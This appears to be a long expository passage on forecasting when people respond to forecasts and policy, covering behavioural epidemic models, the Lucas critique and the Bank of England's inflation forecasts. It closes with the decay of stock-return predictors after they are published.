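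Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, used average percentage errors and found that about two thirds of the case models did worse than a static forecast four weeks ahead. About one third did worse than a linear trend, so the trend was easier to beat, as one would expect if reproduction numbers return to 1. The exact ranking is unreliable because the models covered different periods. The top-ranked model, with an error of 5%, made forecasts only for a short period in which cases did not change direction.

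Extrapolating a trend works better when an epidemic keeps moving in one direction. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram et al., 2022) used a preregistered method to evaluate 15 models from January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. One simple benchmark extended the latest weekly growth rate if cases had moved in the same direction for three weeks. Its average error for cases one week ahead was 31% smaller than persistence's in Germany and 42% smaller in Poland. At two weeks, the advantage shrank to 4% and 8%. The ensemble did better than both benchmarks, but it did not beat persistence for cases three and four weeks ahead when this period was combined with an earlier one.

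Two Polish models did much better than the ensemble. Both were agent-based models, which simulate many separate people, and they predicted that cases would peak around the start of April, while most other models predicted a further rise. Their builders later said they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on 27 March, and that the season may have helped. Two weeks ahead, one of the two had less than half the average error of persistence. Knowing how a particular government reacts improved these forecasts, though the evidence comes largely from a single peak. Cases in Germany began to fall soon afterwards for reasons that remain unclear, and the new federal restrictions came too late to explain the fall alone.

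### Why the first wave is the hardest

Forecasters would like to know the strength of the behavioural response before the first wave peaks, but in SEIRb the response has little effect on transmission while deaths are few. With 0.1 perceived deaths per million per day and γ equal to 1, an α of 0.3 cuts transmission by 3% and an α of 0.6 cuts it by 6%, a difference that noise easily hides. At 5 deaths per million per day, the cuts are 60% and 75%, and the two populations have very different epidemics. Their early data are almost the same, as with the drivers' threshold in the traffic example.

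Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, tested how much data is needed to estimate people's reactions to an epidemic. They used SEIRb, a model in which people respond to risk, to simulate 100 epidemics that differed only in random noise. They then tried to recover the model's settings from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of deaths. With 60 days of data, they estimated the basic transmission rate well but estimated how strongly and how quickly people react poorly, even with the correct model and perfect data. The estimates of people's reactions became reliable only with data from at least one full wave. This was still true when people reacted more slowly, because the first wave also lasted longer.

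They also forecast deaths for the following year using SEIRb, a plain SEIR model, and a version of SEIRb fitted to data on people's contacts as well as to deaths. The table gives the errors, scaled so that SEIRb's error at 60 days is 100.

| Data used | SEIRb | Plain SEIR | SEIRb with contact data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100 | 89 | 92 |
| 120 days | 64 | 193 | 21 |
| 365 days | 18 | 64 | 18 |

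At 60 days the wrong, simpler model forecasts slightly better than the right one because it has fewer parameters to get wrong. A team that chose between them on their early record would pick the simpler model, and two months later its error would be three times as large. Data on contacts help most around the end of the first wave, when they show directly how people have reacted, and add nothing after a year. All these figures come from simulated epidemics in which forecasters know the true equations, so errors early in a real epidemic should be larger.

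Osi and Ghaffarzadegan warn forecasters against relying on a behavioural response borrowed from another country or an earlier disease. People in different places react differently to the same number of deaths, whereas a disease's incubation period is much the same everywhere.

### Behavioural models tested in 2026

Many researchers have built behavioural models, but few have tested the models' forecasts. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of COVID-19 models with endogenous behaviour. Researchers had fitted 68% of these models to real data but had compared forecasts with outcomes for only 25%. The gap persists in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026), which compares four models of New York City's waves only on the data used to fit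 them.

Hong and colleagues did test forecasts, using a model in which a share x of the population keeps its distance, which reduces transmission to β0 × (1 − x). The share grows when distancing has a higher payoff than ignoring the advice to distance, and the payoffs depend on how many people are infected. They estimated the payoffs from 120 days of hospital data in four American states during the first year of the pandemic, then forecast infections over the next 60 and 90 days. For comparison, they used the same model with x fixed at zero, so only the seasons could change transmission.

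| State | Change in error, 60 days | Change in error, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In the first three states, the seasonal model predicted that infections would die away quickly and missed the next wave. In Colorado, seasonal effects alone produced a second wave in the model, so including behaviour added little. This is grounds for caution about the other three states too, since a model can reproduce a wave without getting its cause right.

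The comparison was easy to win because Hong and colleagues did not include persistence, which had beaten many models during the pandemic, and a forecast that infections will fade away is a weak baseline in a year of repeated waves. The estimated payoffs are also unstable. As the training data for Texas grew from 90 to 150 days, the inferred pattern of incentives changed type twice. Texans may have changed how they responded to risk, or the data may not have been enough to determine the type.

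In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of a formula to represent behaviour. They started with diaries in which French people had recorded all their contacts on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each diary, they gave the language model the person's age, the restrictions in force and the state of the epidemic, and used it to predict which contacts the person would keep. They combined these predictions into a table of contacts between age groups and fed it into an epidemic model. The epidemic model's forecast for each week then became part of the language model's input for the next.

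They tested the system on 13 four-week forecasts of hospital admissions in autumn 2020. Its average error score was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model driven by data on people's movements and at least 3,047 for three statistical extrapolation methods, including exponential smoothing. At one week, however, it scored about the same as the best of those three methods (782 and 781). Its advantage appeared from the second week onward, much as in the American death forecasts.

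The system's largest errors came in forecasts made shortly before France's second lockdown. It simulated how people would respond to the existing rules, but Mao and colleagues kept those rules fixed, so it could not predict that the government would change them. The language model may also have absorbed accounts of the French epidemic during its training. Mao and colleagues removed the dates and the name of the disease from its instructions, and found similar results when they put them back. The evidence so far covers one wave in one country, and they accept that only a new epidemic can settle whether hindsight helped the forecasts.

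In *SL-BiLEM*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) also test forecasts under sudden new rules. Their SEIR model learns from the data how caution depends on risk, within two limits: caution cannot fall as risk rises, and it cannot jump from one day to the next. They trained several models on a period with nothing stricter than official advice, then tested them on a strict lockdown. The most accurate model before the lockdown was a neural network without any model of transmission. Its error rose by 1,142% in the lockdown, while the SEIR model's error rose by 53%. The SEIR model's inputs include the strictness of the rules, so the test covers how well it predicts the effects of a known policy, not whether a government will adopt one.

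The gain was less consistent on real outbreaks. The model had the smallest errors for COVID-19 on a cruise ship and influenza in a British boarding school, but each outbreak supplied only 14 days of data. For COVID-19 in Illinois schools, its error was 7.12, slightly higher than the 6.93 of an SEIR model with a very crude behavioural response, in which people become cautious once cases pass a threshold.

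### Projections for stated scenarios

Another approach is scenario projection, in which modellers state their assumptions about what is hardest to forecast, such as restrictions and vaccination, and work out what would follow. Like an experience curve, this gives a conditional forecast.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has projected the course of the epidemic under different scenarios since December 2020. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, each round of projections usually varies two influences, chosen from vaccination, restrictions, new variants and fading immunity. A round might combine fast or slow vaccination with strict or loose restrictions, which makes four scenarios. Several teams then use their own models to project every scenario 3 to 24 months ahead. The hub had completed 16 rounds by the time of the report.

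The hub combines the teams' results by pooling their probabilities, which preserves the disagreements between models. If one model gives a range of 90 to 110 deaths and another gives 190 to 210, the combined forecast treats both ranges as likely, so it is suitably uncertain. Averaging the ends of the ranges would produce 140 to 160, which is outside both models' ranges.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* examines nearly 1.8 million of these projections. They date from February 2021 to November 2022, according to *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a study of similar work in England. The US scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated variants made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the pooled projection was consistently more reliable than any single model,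 and the intervals contained close to the intended share of outcomes.

That is a far better record than that of case forecasts, whose intervals failed within four weeks, but the tasks differ. The evaluators knew what had happened, so they could identify the periods in which a scenario was valid. A hospital manager in the middle of a scenario round had several projections and no probabilities for choosing among them. The 22 weeks is also an average, and a user could not tell in advance when a particular scenario would stop being valid.

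When Mao and colleagues gave their system the restrictions that the French government later adopted, its average error was 2.8% after one week and 21.7% after four. They also projected that keeping the late October rules instead of imposing the second lockdown would have led to 46% more hospital admissions over four weeks. No data can confirm that number, because France did lock down. Published projections may also change what people and governments do, which makes them even harder to check.

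Modellers who use scenarios do not have to predict a government's choices, but scenarios cover only the possibilities that someone thought to include. The assumptions in the American projections failed because the virus had evolved. Even a model that described human caution perfectly would have missed the new variant, at least until it began to cause deaths and people reacted to them.

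## Inflation when people learn a new policy

People react to the number of deaths in an epidemic, but in an economy they also react to policy. The wages and prices they set and the investments they make today depend on what they expect the government and the central bank to do next. To forecast inflation, a central bank therefore has to predict what people expect it to do.

### The Phillips curve

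In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had risen faster in years when unemployment was low. He explained that employers who are short of workers bid wages up (Clement 2001, *The Magic's Gone*). Higher wages raise costs, which pushes up prices. According to the San Francisco Fed (2002), part of the US central bank, many economists in the early 1960s believed that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

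Suppose that an economy follows this equation, with everything in percent:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

Employers and workers agree on pay in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour costs less in real terms and firms hire more people. When inflation matches expectations, unemployment is 5%, which economists call the natural rate.

For many years inflation has stayed near 2%, and people expect 2%. An economist who plots the data finds years with 1.5% inflation and 6% unemployment, and others with 2.5% inflation and 4% unemployment. The line through these points suggests that 3% inflation would lower unemployment to 3%. The government raises inflation to 3%, and in the first year unemployment falls as predicted. Then people come to expect 3% inflation and write it into their contracts, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays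 at 3%. To hold unemployment at 3%, the government would have to surprise people again with 4% inflation, then with 5%, and so on.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps made this argument in the late 1960s, before the data supported it. In the United States, low unemployment coincided with high inflation from 1959 to 1969, but Clement reports virtually no correlation over the next 30 years. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together.

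### Adaptive and rational expectations

How quickly the gain in jobs disappears depends on how people form their expectations. Under adaptive expectations, they use exponential smoothing, correcting their last forecast by a fraction α of its error. Under rational expectations, they use everything they know, including about policy, so their forecasts are right on average and their errors follow no pattern they could have noticed.

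The table shows unemployment after the government raises inflation from 2% to 3%. The adaptive public has an α of 0.5. The rational public has heard the new policy announced and believes it.

| Year | Forecast from the old line | Adaptive public | Rational public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Adaptive expectations imply that people can keep making the same error without ever noticing, which is hard to believe. If the government raises inflation by one point every year, people with an α of 0.5 end up underestimating inflation by two points every year, and unemployment stays at 1% for as long as the policy lasts.

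But adaptive expectations can be reasonable. In 1960 John Muth showed that exponential smoothing is the best possible forecast of a series that combines lasting random changes with temporary noise. The best α is higher when the lasting changes are larger relative to the noise, because people should then react more strongly to the latest figure. A government that changes how inflation behaves therefore also changes the α that a sensible person would use.

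### Lucas's argument

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas turned this point into a general objection to how economists advised governments. These economists estimated large models from past data and used them to predict the effects of a proposed policy. Lucas's argument has three premises.

1. The equations of such a model describe decisions that people and firms make, such as how much to spend, invest or produce.
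2. People choose these decision rules to suit the behaviour of the things they have to forecast, such as prices, incomes and taxes. If that behaviour changes, so do the best rules.
3. A new policy changes that behaviour.

A new policy therefore changes the equations, so economists cannot use the old ones to work out its effects, however well they fit the past. In the example above, the number 2 in the economist's line is the public's expectation under the old policy, though it looks like a constant of the economy.

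Few people dispute the first premise. Most of the disagreement is about how large the change is in the other two. People may hold on to their old rules for years, and a new policy may differ too little from the old one for anyone to notice.

Lucas's own model of the Phillips curve shows that the slope can change as well as the level. A baker sees the price of bread rise but cannot tell at once whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. Only the first is a reason to bake more. A sensible baker responds to a fraction of the rise equal to

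τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the price of bread relative to other prices, and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If an erratic government triples σ², it falls to one quarter, and the same inflation surprise now raises output by only half as much.

Lucas gave another example in which the error is large. In 1967 Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect investment, implicitly assuming that firms expect every change to be permanent. But governments often use investment tax credits as a temporary stimulus, and a firm that expects a credit to expire has a strong reason to buy machines before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. He assumed that firms adjust fully within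 a year, and thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller.

### Forecasting under an old policy and choosing a new one

Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the large models and expected them to improve. He wrote that for such forecasts his conclusion was "of only occasional significance", though people sometimes cite him as if he had shown that extrapolation cannot work in economics. As long as the government in the example keeps inflation near 2%, an economist can forecast well with the fitted line without considering expectations, but the line is not a reliable guide to what 3% inflation would do.

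Forecasting under an unchanged policy and making a conditional forecast for a new one are different tasks, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. The first requires only a pattern that lasts, while the second must include the public's response to the new policy, which the old data may not contain. Lucas noted that forecasters were already departing from their own theory to cope with drift in the economy. They re-estimated their equations often and, when an equation had been wrong in the same direction for several periods, shifted its level to compensate.

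The two tasks partly overlap. When people know that an income tax rise is temporary, they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income, which makes even short-term forecasts less accurate. A forecaster outside the government who assumes that policy will stay the same will still be wrong if it changes.

As a remedy, Lucas proposed that economists compare policy rules, which are fixed ways of setting taxes or interest rates in response to events, and estimate how people's behaviour depends on the rule. This is possible only for rules that the public knows and understands. He thought no model could ever predict the effects of a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

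### How much the critique matters in practice

Evidence of the effect that Lucas described has been scarce. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in a large citation index that cited his paper and found virtually none with data that confirmed his critique. They also described many studies that contradict it for particular relationships, including their own example, the demand for money in Britain. These studies test whether an equation stays the same when the process behind its explanatory variables changes. Lucas said it would not. A later review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), pooled the published results and found that support for the critique disappeared once the reviewers discounted models with questionable specifications.

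This does not mean that people fail to look ahead, as Rudebusch (2002) showed in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*. He simulated economies in which people had rational expectations, so the Lucas critique held by construction. Halfway through each simulation, the central bank changed its rule for setting interest rates. He based the size of the change on published estimates of how the Federal Reserve's behaviour had shifted around 1980. He then fitted an ordinary extrapolating model, in which inflation and output depend only on the past, and ran a standard test for a structural break at the date of the change.

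If there is no break, this test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. In the simulations with a real change of policy and forward-looking people, it typically reported a break 6% of the time, and never more than 16%. Detection was easier than it would be in reality, because Rudebusch gave the test the correct date and assumed the public understood the new rule at once. The coefficients themselves changed little, so the test's weakness was not the only reason it found so few breaks. When he roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on the economy, the detection rate rose to as much as 45%. The published version, Rudebusch (2005), draws the same conclusion.

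So we can infer little from the missing evidence about whether people look ahead. It does suggest that extrapolating models remained usable through policy changes of the size seen in postwar America, although Rudebusch warned against relying on them for policies outside past experience.

Even this conclusion depends on assuming that the Federal Reserve responded more strongly to inflation before 1980 than most of Rudebusch's estimates suggest. According to two of the three sets he used, it raised interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. Under such a policy, a rise in inflation lowers the real cost of borrowing, which pushes inflation up further. Rudebusch's method required a stable economy, so he increased these responses to slightly more than one point. He also strengthened the later rules to keep the change in policy about as large, but he had removed the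 most dangerous feature of the old policy. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (Surico and Lubik, 2010) kept the weak response, and in its simulations the shift in policy did produce breaks in both the coefficients and the size of the errors. The critique may therefore have mattered most in the 1970s.

A central bank also makes many decisions that are too small to count as a new policy. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) developed a way to identify them. In its theory, people cannot see which policy is in force and have to infer it from the central bank's actions. An action has a direct effect and may have a further effect by changing people's beliefs about the policy. Extrapolating models capture only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha compare the size of this direct effect with the normal effects of the bank's past surprises. If it is well below two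 standard deviations, they call the action modest and trust the model.

In the example, suppose that inflation under the old policy averages 2% and varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A single year at 3% is ordinary. But the standard deviation of a four-year average is half a point, so four years at 3% are two standard deviations above the old average, and people have good reason to suspect a new policy. Leeper and Zha likewise found that a small but persistent action is more likely to make a model unreliable than a large but brief one.

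They applied the test to decisions the Federal Reserve faced in autumn 1990, when its interest rate was 8.2%. Even leaving the rate unchanged for four years would have moved output by 7 standard deviations and prices by 4.5, so the model's forecasts for this policy were worthless. Raising the rate to about 9% for a few months was modest, with no effect above 1.5 standard deviations, but it still changed the forecasts meaningfully. The model gave a 53% chance of a recession in 1991 with the increase, compared with 27% under the rate cuts the Federal Reserve actually made. The chance that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 was 57% with the increase and 36% with the cuts.

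In the end, the Federal Reserve cut rates, and inflation had fallen to 3% by 1992. A modest action removes only one source of forecast error. The test also compares an action only with past actions, so it identifies unusual policies but does not predict their effects.

### Phillips curves against a naive forecast

A Phillips curve that includes expectations should at least forecast inflation under an unchanged policy. The usual version predicts that inflation will rise when unemployment is below the natural rate and fall when unemployment is above it. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) used American data from 1984 to 1999 to compare three such models with a persistence forecast based on inflation over the past year.

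None of the models was more accurate than persistence. Clement reports that persistence was 88% more accurate than the textbook version and at least 4% more accurate than a model using an index of 85 economic indicators. It was about as accurate as the remaining model. The Federal Reserve's staff did no better from 1984 to 1996, even though they included many economists and had a great deal of other information. The ratio of their errors to those of persistence was 1.01.

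The relationship had weakened. According to the curve estimated on data from 1960 to 1983, unemployment of 4% would raise the inflation rate by one percentage point over the following year, compared with only a quarter of a point on the later data.

The result does not hold for every period or forecast horizon. According to the San Francisco Fed, Fisher, Liu and Zhou found in a follow-up that the Phillips curve forecast inflation better than persistence did between 1977 and 1984, and was consistently better for forecasts two years ahead. It also predicted the direction of change correctly 60% to 70% of the time, while Atkeson and Ohanian had found it no better than a coin toss. In 2009 Stock and Watson found that Phillips curves help mainly when unemployment is far from its natural rate, which was rare in the calm years after 1984.

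The central bank may be part of the explanation. If it successfully raises interest rates whenever low unemployment threatens to push up inflation, inflation stays near its target at any level of unemployment. The Phillips curve then disappears from the data even though the mechanism behind it still works, much as a good thermostat hides the effect of the weather on room temperature. Persistence did well during the pandemic for a similar reason, because people's reactions kept the reproduction number near 1. In both cases, the naive forecast depends on the central bank or the public continuing to react.

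### Models with expectations, and lessons from past surprises

In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Leeper described two unhelpful reactions to Lucas. Some economists decided statistical models were useless for analysing policy. Others believed that new models built from individual decisions would let them fine-tune the economy after all.

Apart from agent-based models, most of these new structural models assume rational expectations. Their equations describe preferences and technology, which should not change with policy, so economists can work out the response to a new policy from the model. But the stability of the equations has to be tested. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some forward-looking models may be less stable than extrapolating models, which also fitted the data better. Rudebusch lists similar failures for an investment equation and for a model of the whole economy. If an economist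 is wrong about how people form expectations, the mistake will distort the numbers in the model that are supposed to be permanent, and they will change with the policy.

These models have not forecast especially well either. In 2010 Edge and Gürkaynak compared one model's forecasts of American growth and inflation with those of the Federal Reserve's staff and a statistical model, and found that all three forecast poorly.

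In 2023 McKay and Wolf showed how to predict the effects of some new policies without a complete structural model. They use past occasions when a central bank surprised people, either by changing interest rates or by changing what people expected rates to be later. Suppose an unexpected one-point rise in interest rates that lasts only this year lowers next year's inflation by 0.2 points, and news today of a one-point rise next year lowers it by 0.3. If a new rule would, in the same situation, set rates one point higher this year and half a point higher next year, adding the first effect to half of the second gives a fall of 0.35 points. Because people learn of both increases at the start, they are in the same position as people who know the new rule.

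The method requires past policy surprises that differ enough in their timing to reproduce the new rule, and economists have reliable estimates for only a few. The effects of these surprises must also be proportional to their size and add together, and people must respond only to the expected path of interest rates, not to the rule that produced it. The last condition fails for Lucas's baker, whose response to prices depends on how erratic policy is. No one can check the method's answer against an outcome, because the alternative policy never happened.

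### Correcting quickly after a break

Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle accept that forecasters will not foresee most structural breaks and ask how to reduce the forecast errors that follow. Shifts in the average level of a series harm forecasts most, because a standard model keeps predicting a return to the old average.

Suppose inflation averages 2% and closes half of any gap to that average each year, and a forecaster has estimated both correctly. Then the average jumps to 6% for four years and falls back to 2% in the fifth. The corrected model in the table adds the old model's latest error to its next forecast.

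| Year | Inflation | Old model | Persistence | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Every method gets the first year wrong. The old model then keeps forecasting inflation two percentage points too low, and a forecaster who watches for runs of similar errors can see that something has changed. The corrected model is right from the second year, although the correction doesn't explain why inflation rose. But when average inflation falls back, the corrected model's forecasts are two points too high, while the old model is right again.

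When there is no break, the latest error is pure noise, and correcting the next forecast by adding it makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a few large errors are bad luck or a sign of a new situation. The public faces the same problem when it tries to recognise a new policy.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

British inflation began to rise rapidly in 2021 and reached 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* explains that the Bank at first treated the rise as temporary and badly underestimated the effect of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It attributes these errors to too much faith in anchored expectations, the idea that businesses and households would keep expecting low inflation. It adds that central banks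 in several other European countries made even larger errors.

This was mainly a failure to forecast under an existing policy. Lucas's argument does not explain it, because the Bank had not adopted a new target and the first cause was a series of outside shocks. But the failure exposed a related weakness in the Bank's evidence, which after decades of low inflation included very little data on how people form expectations when prices rise by 11% a year. The Bank's main model had the same gap, even though it included forward-looking expectations.

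The Bank would also have made large errors with simple extrapolation. Inflation was 4.2% in October 2021, 11.1% a year later and 4.6% a year after that. A persistence forecast made one year ahead would have been 6.9 points too low for October 2022 and 6.5 points too high for October 2023. Extending the latest yearly change would have given 18% for October 2023. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) formally evaluates the Bank's inflation forecasts and concludes that they were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years.

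Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *How the Bank of England could have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation*, are more critical. They accept that unpredictable shocks explain part of the failure but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. Its one-step-ahead forecasts had large errors in the same direction, which should have warned it of a shift. They calculate that forecasts would have been accurate if the Bank had first corrected the level and then quickly switched to a trend with a new slope. Because they already knew the outcome, this calculation shows that a suitable correction existed, but not that forecasters would have chosen it at the time. One-step-ahead accuracy is also of limited use to a central bank, because interest rates take a year or more to fully affect inflation.

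In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, appeared in April 2024 and made 12 recommendations. Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* reports that Bernanke found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's main model. He also criticised the complicated process of combining staff projections with the views of the committee that sets interest rates, which could produce a forecast nobody believed in. He recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and give less prominence to its central forecast.

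The Bank of England welcomed the review and has since changed the role of its forecasts. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) explains that the committee now also uses other kinds of analysis to make its decisions. The Bank also examines its past errors more regularly. *Learning from forecast errors* (2026) describes new tools for this, including a comparison with benchmark models.

Scenarios suit the problem Lucas identified, because the Bank can work out what would happen if people stopped expecting inflation to return to 2%, and how the Bank would respond. But it can check a scenario against the outcome only if the scenario's conditions occur, as with the epidemic projections. To learn whether its forecasting has improved, the Bank still has to publish ordinary forecasts and compare them with simple benchmarks, ideally through another period as unusual as 2022.

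## Stock returns after a predictor is published

Households may take years to learn a new inflation policy. Professional investors have a stronger reason to learn quickly, because they can profit by forecasting which shares will rise and buying them first. Their purchases push prices up, which leaves a smaller rise for the next forecaster to predict.

### From predictor to portfolio

A return predictor is a company characteristic that has tended to precede high or low returns on its shares. One example is momentum, in which shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising. To measure how well a predictor works, researchers typically rank stocks by it every month, buy the 20% with the highest predicted returns and sell short the 20% with the lowest. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, and so gains if the price falls. If the stocks bought rise by 1.2% in a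 month and those sold short rise by 0.6%, the portfolio earns 0.6%. Market-wide movements affect both groups and largely cancel out.

An investor who expects the portfolio to keep earning its past average is extrapolating. Suppose a share chosen using the predictor costs $100 and will be worth $110 in a year, a gain of 10%. Traders who learn of the predictor buy the share until its price reaches $105.60. Anyone who buys at that price gains only 4.2%, while existing owners have made 5.6% at once. That quick gain makes the predictor's record look especially good just when its future return has shrunk.

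### What happened to 97 predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 published studies and followed them until 2013. They split each predictor's record into the original study's sample, the months between the end of that sample and publication (56 on average), and the months after publication (156 on average).

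In the original samples, the average portfolio earned 0.58% a month. A regression estimates that returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication. The raw averages were 31% and 55% lower.

McLean and Pontiff separated luck from learning by looking at returns between the end of a study's sample and its publication. Journals tend to publish striking results, so part of a predictor's original return is probably luck, which should disappear as soon as the sample ends. Most investors, however, hear of the predictor only when the study appears. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 points of the fall to luck and at least 32 to investors who learned from the study, since some traders read studies before publication. The figures below are for a predictor that earned 10% a year in its original sample.

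| Period | Return per year | Fall from the original 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 10.0% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 7.4% | 2.6 points |
| After publication | 4.2% | 5.8 points, at least 3.2 of them from learning |

After publication, an investor who extrapolated the original return would have been wrong by 5.8 points, compared with 4.2 points for a forecast of zero.

Returns fell most after publication for the predictors with the highest original returns and the strongest statistical evidence. A predictor whose original return was one standard deviation above average lost about 0.22 percentage points a month more than the average predictor. Predictors built only from prices and trading data also lost more than other types, though this difference could be due to chance.

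Trading changed in ways that fit the learning explanation. After publication, trading volume in the relevant stocks rose by 18.7%. Short sellers had already bet more heavily against the stocks that the predictor ranked lowest than against those it ranked highest, and this gap grew from 0.14% to 0.46% of all shares. Each predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors and stopped moving with those of unpublished ones, as expected if the same funds traded on all the published ones.

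The exact percentages are less certain than they look. In a 2013 draft covering 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the two falls at only about 10% and 35%.

### Luck, cheaper trading or learning

Researchers who test thousands of characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by chance, a problem known as data mining. Linnainmaa and Roberts examined 36 accounting predictors in the years before and after those covered by the original studies. Returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60% lower in both periods than in the original samples. Traders in the earlier period could not have learned from studies published later, so Linnainmaa and Roberts attribute the drop to data mining.

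The timing of the decay, however, suggests a real fall in expected returns rather than luck in the original sample. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) notes that a lucky return should disappear within months of the end of the sample, whereas the actual decline took about ten years to reach 50%. It attributes 38 of those 50 percentage points to the fall in expected returns. McLean and Pontiff likewise found virtually no decline in the first 12 months after the sample, although their estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

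Even if the decline is real, publication may not have caused it. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer generate 29,000 accounting ratios. For each published predictor, they selected the ratios that had also predicted returns in the original study's sample period. After that period, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the selected ratios kept 51%. Journals had never recommended most of these ratios, so traders must have found them another way, or eroded their returns by trading on similar published predictors. Luck alone would not explain the returns that remained, since portfolios that Chen and colleagues selected by the letters in companies' ticker symbols later returned about zero.

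The same study tests whether the decay reflects a general change in markets. American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar in 2001, and computerised trading then spread, which made it cheaper to exploit any pattern. In a regression that doesn't account for this change, predictors lose 42% of their return after the original sample, not counting those their discoverers explained as a reward for risk, which lost even more. When Chen and colleagues allow all returns to be lower after 2004, the 42% loss disappears, but the margin of error is wide enough that a loss of about a quarter remains possible.

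McLean and Pontiff had reached the opposite conclusion by comparing published and unpublished predictors in the same month, which removes any trend common to both. Returns were still 53% lower after publication. This design is better, but it needs enough unpublished predictors for comparison, and journals had published half of the 97 predictors by 2001. It therefore provides less evidence about the years in which Chen and colleagues find most of the decline.

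Evidence from other countries complicates both the data-mining and the learning explanations. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets between 1980 and 2015. In the United States, returns fell by 38% after the original sample period and by 62% after publication. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable decline after publication. Data mining cannot easily explain this, because in major foreign markets the predictors still earned about two thirds of their original American return in years the original studies had not covered. But foreign traders can read the same journals, so learning alone should have reduced returns abroad too.

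Jacobs and Müller found that predictors' returns declined after publication in major foreign markets only in some tests restricted to large companies or to predictors that had been about as profitable there as in America. They suggest that barriers to investing across borders keep traders from exploiting the predictors they know about. Most of the original studies also used American data, which gave traders less reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

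Ivković and Zekhnini (2026), in *Publication Effect*, looked more directly for learning. They took 34 predictors based on company accounts and identified the day each company's figures became public. Before a predictor was published, the share price moved a little on that day and then drifted in the same direction for a long time. After publication, most of the adjustment happened within days. The change was largest for predictors that also forecast a company's later earnings, which suggests that traders had learned which figures mattered. A coincidence in old data would not make prices respond more strongly to new accounts. Some of the change may reflect faster trading in general, because the basic comparison is between earlier and later years.

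Luck therefore explains only part of the decay. It is harder to say how much traders learned from the journals and how much they discovered themselves as computers and trading became cheaper.

### Why some of the gain remains

Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use it to earn more than a fair reward for risk. In practice, traders have no reason to compete for a gain that is smaller than the cost of capturing it. If a portfolio costs 3% a year to trade, they will stop competing for the gain once it falls to 3%.

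*What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 published predictors. The median return was 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% after that. A typical portfolio replaces about 40% of its holdings every month, which costs around 0.20% even with fairly cheap trading, about as much as the return after 2005. Among larger companies, whose shares are cheaper to trade, the median return fell from 0.26% to 0.07%.

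Risk also discourages traders. The price of a volatile stock may move further in the wrong direction before it corrects, and a trader using borrowed money may have to sell at a loss. McLean and Pontiff found that predictors concentrated in volatile stocks earned higher returns after publication than other predictors did.

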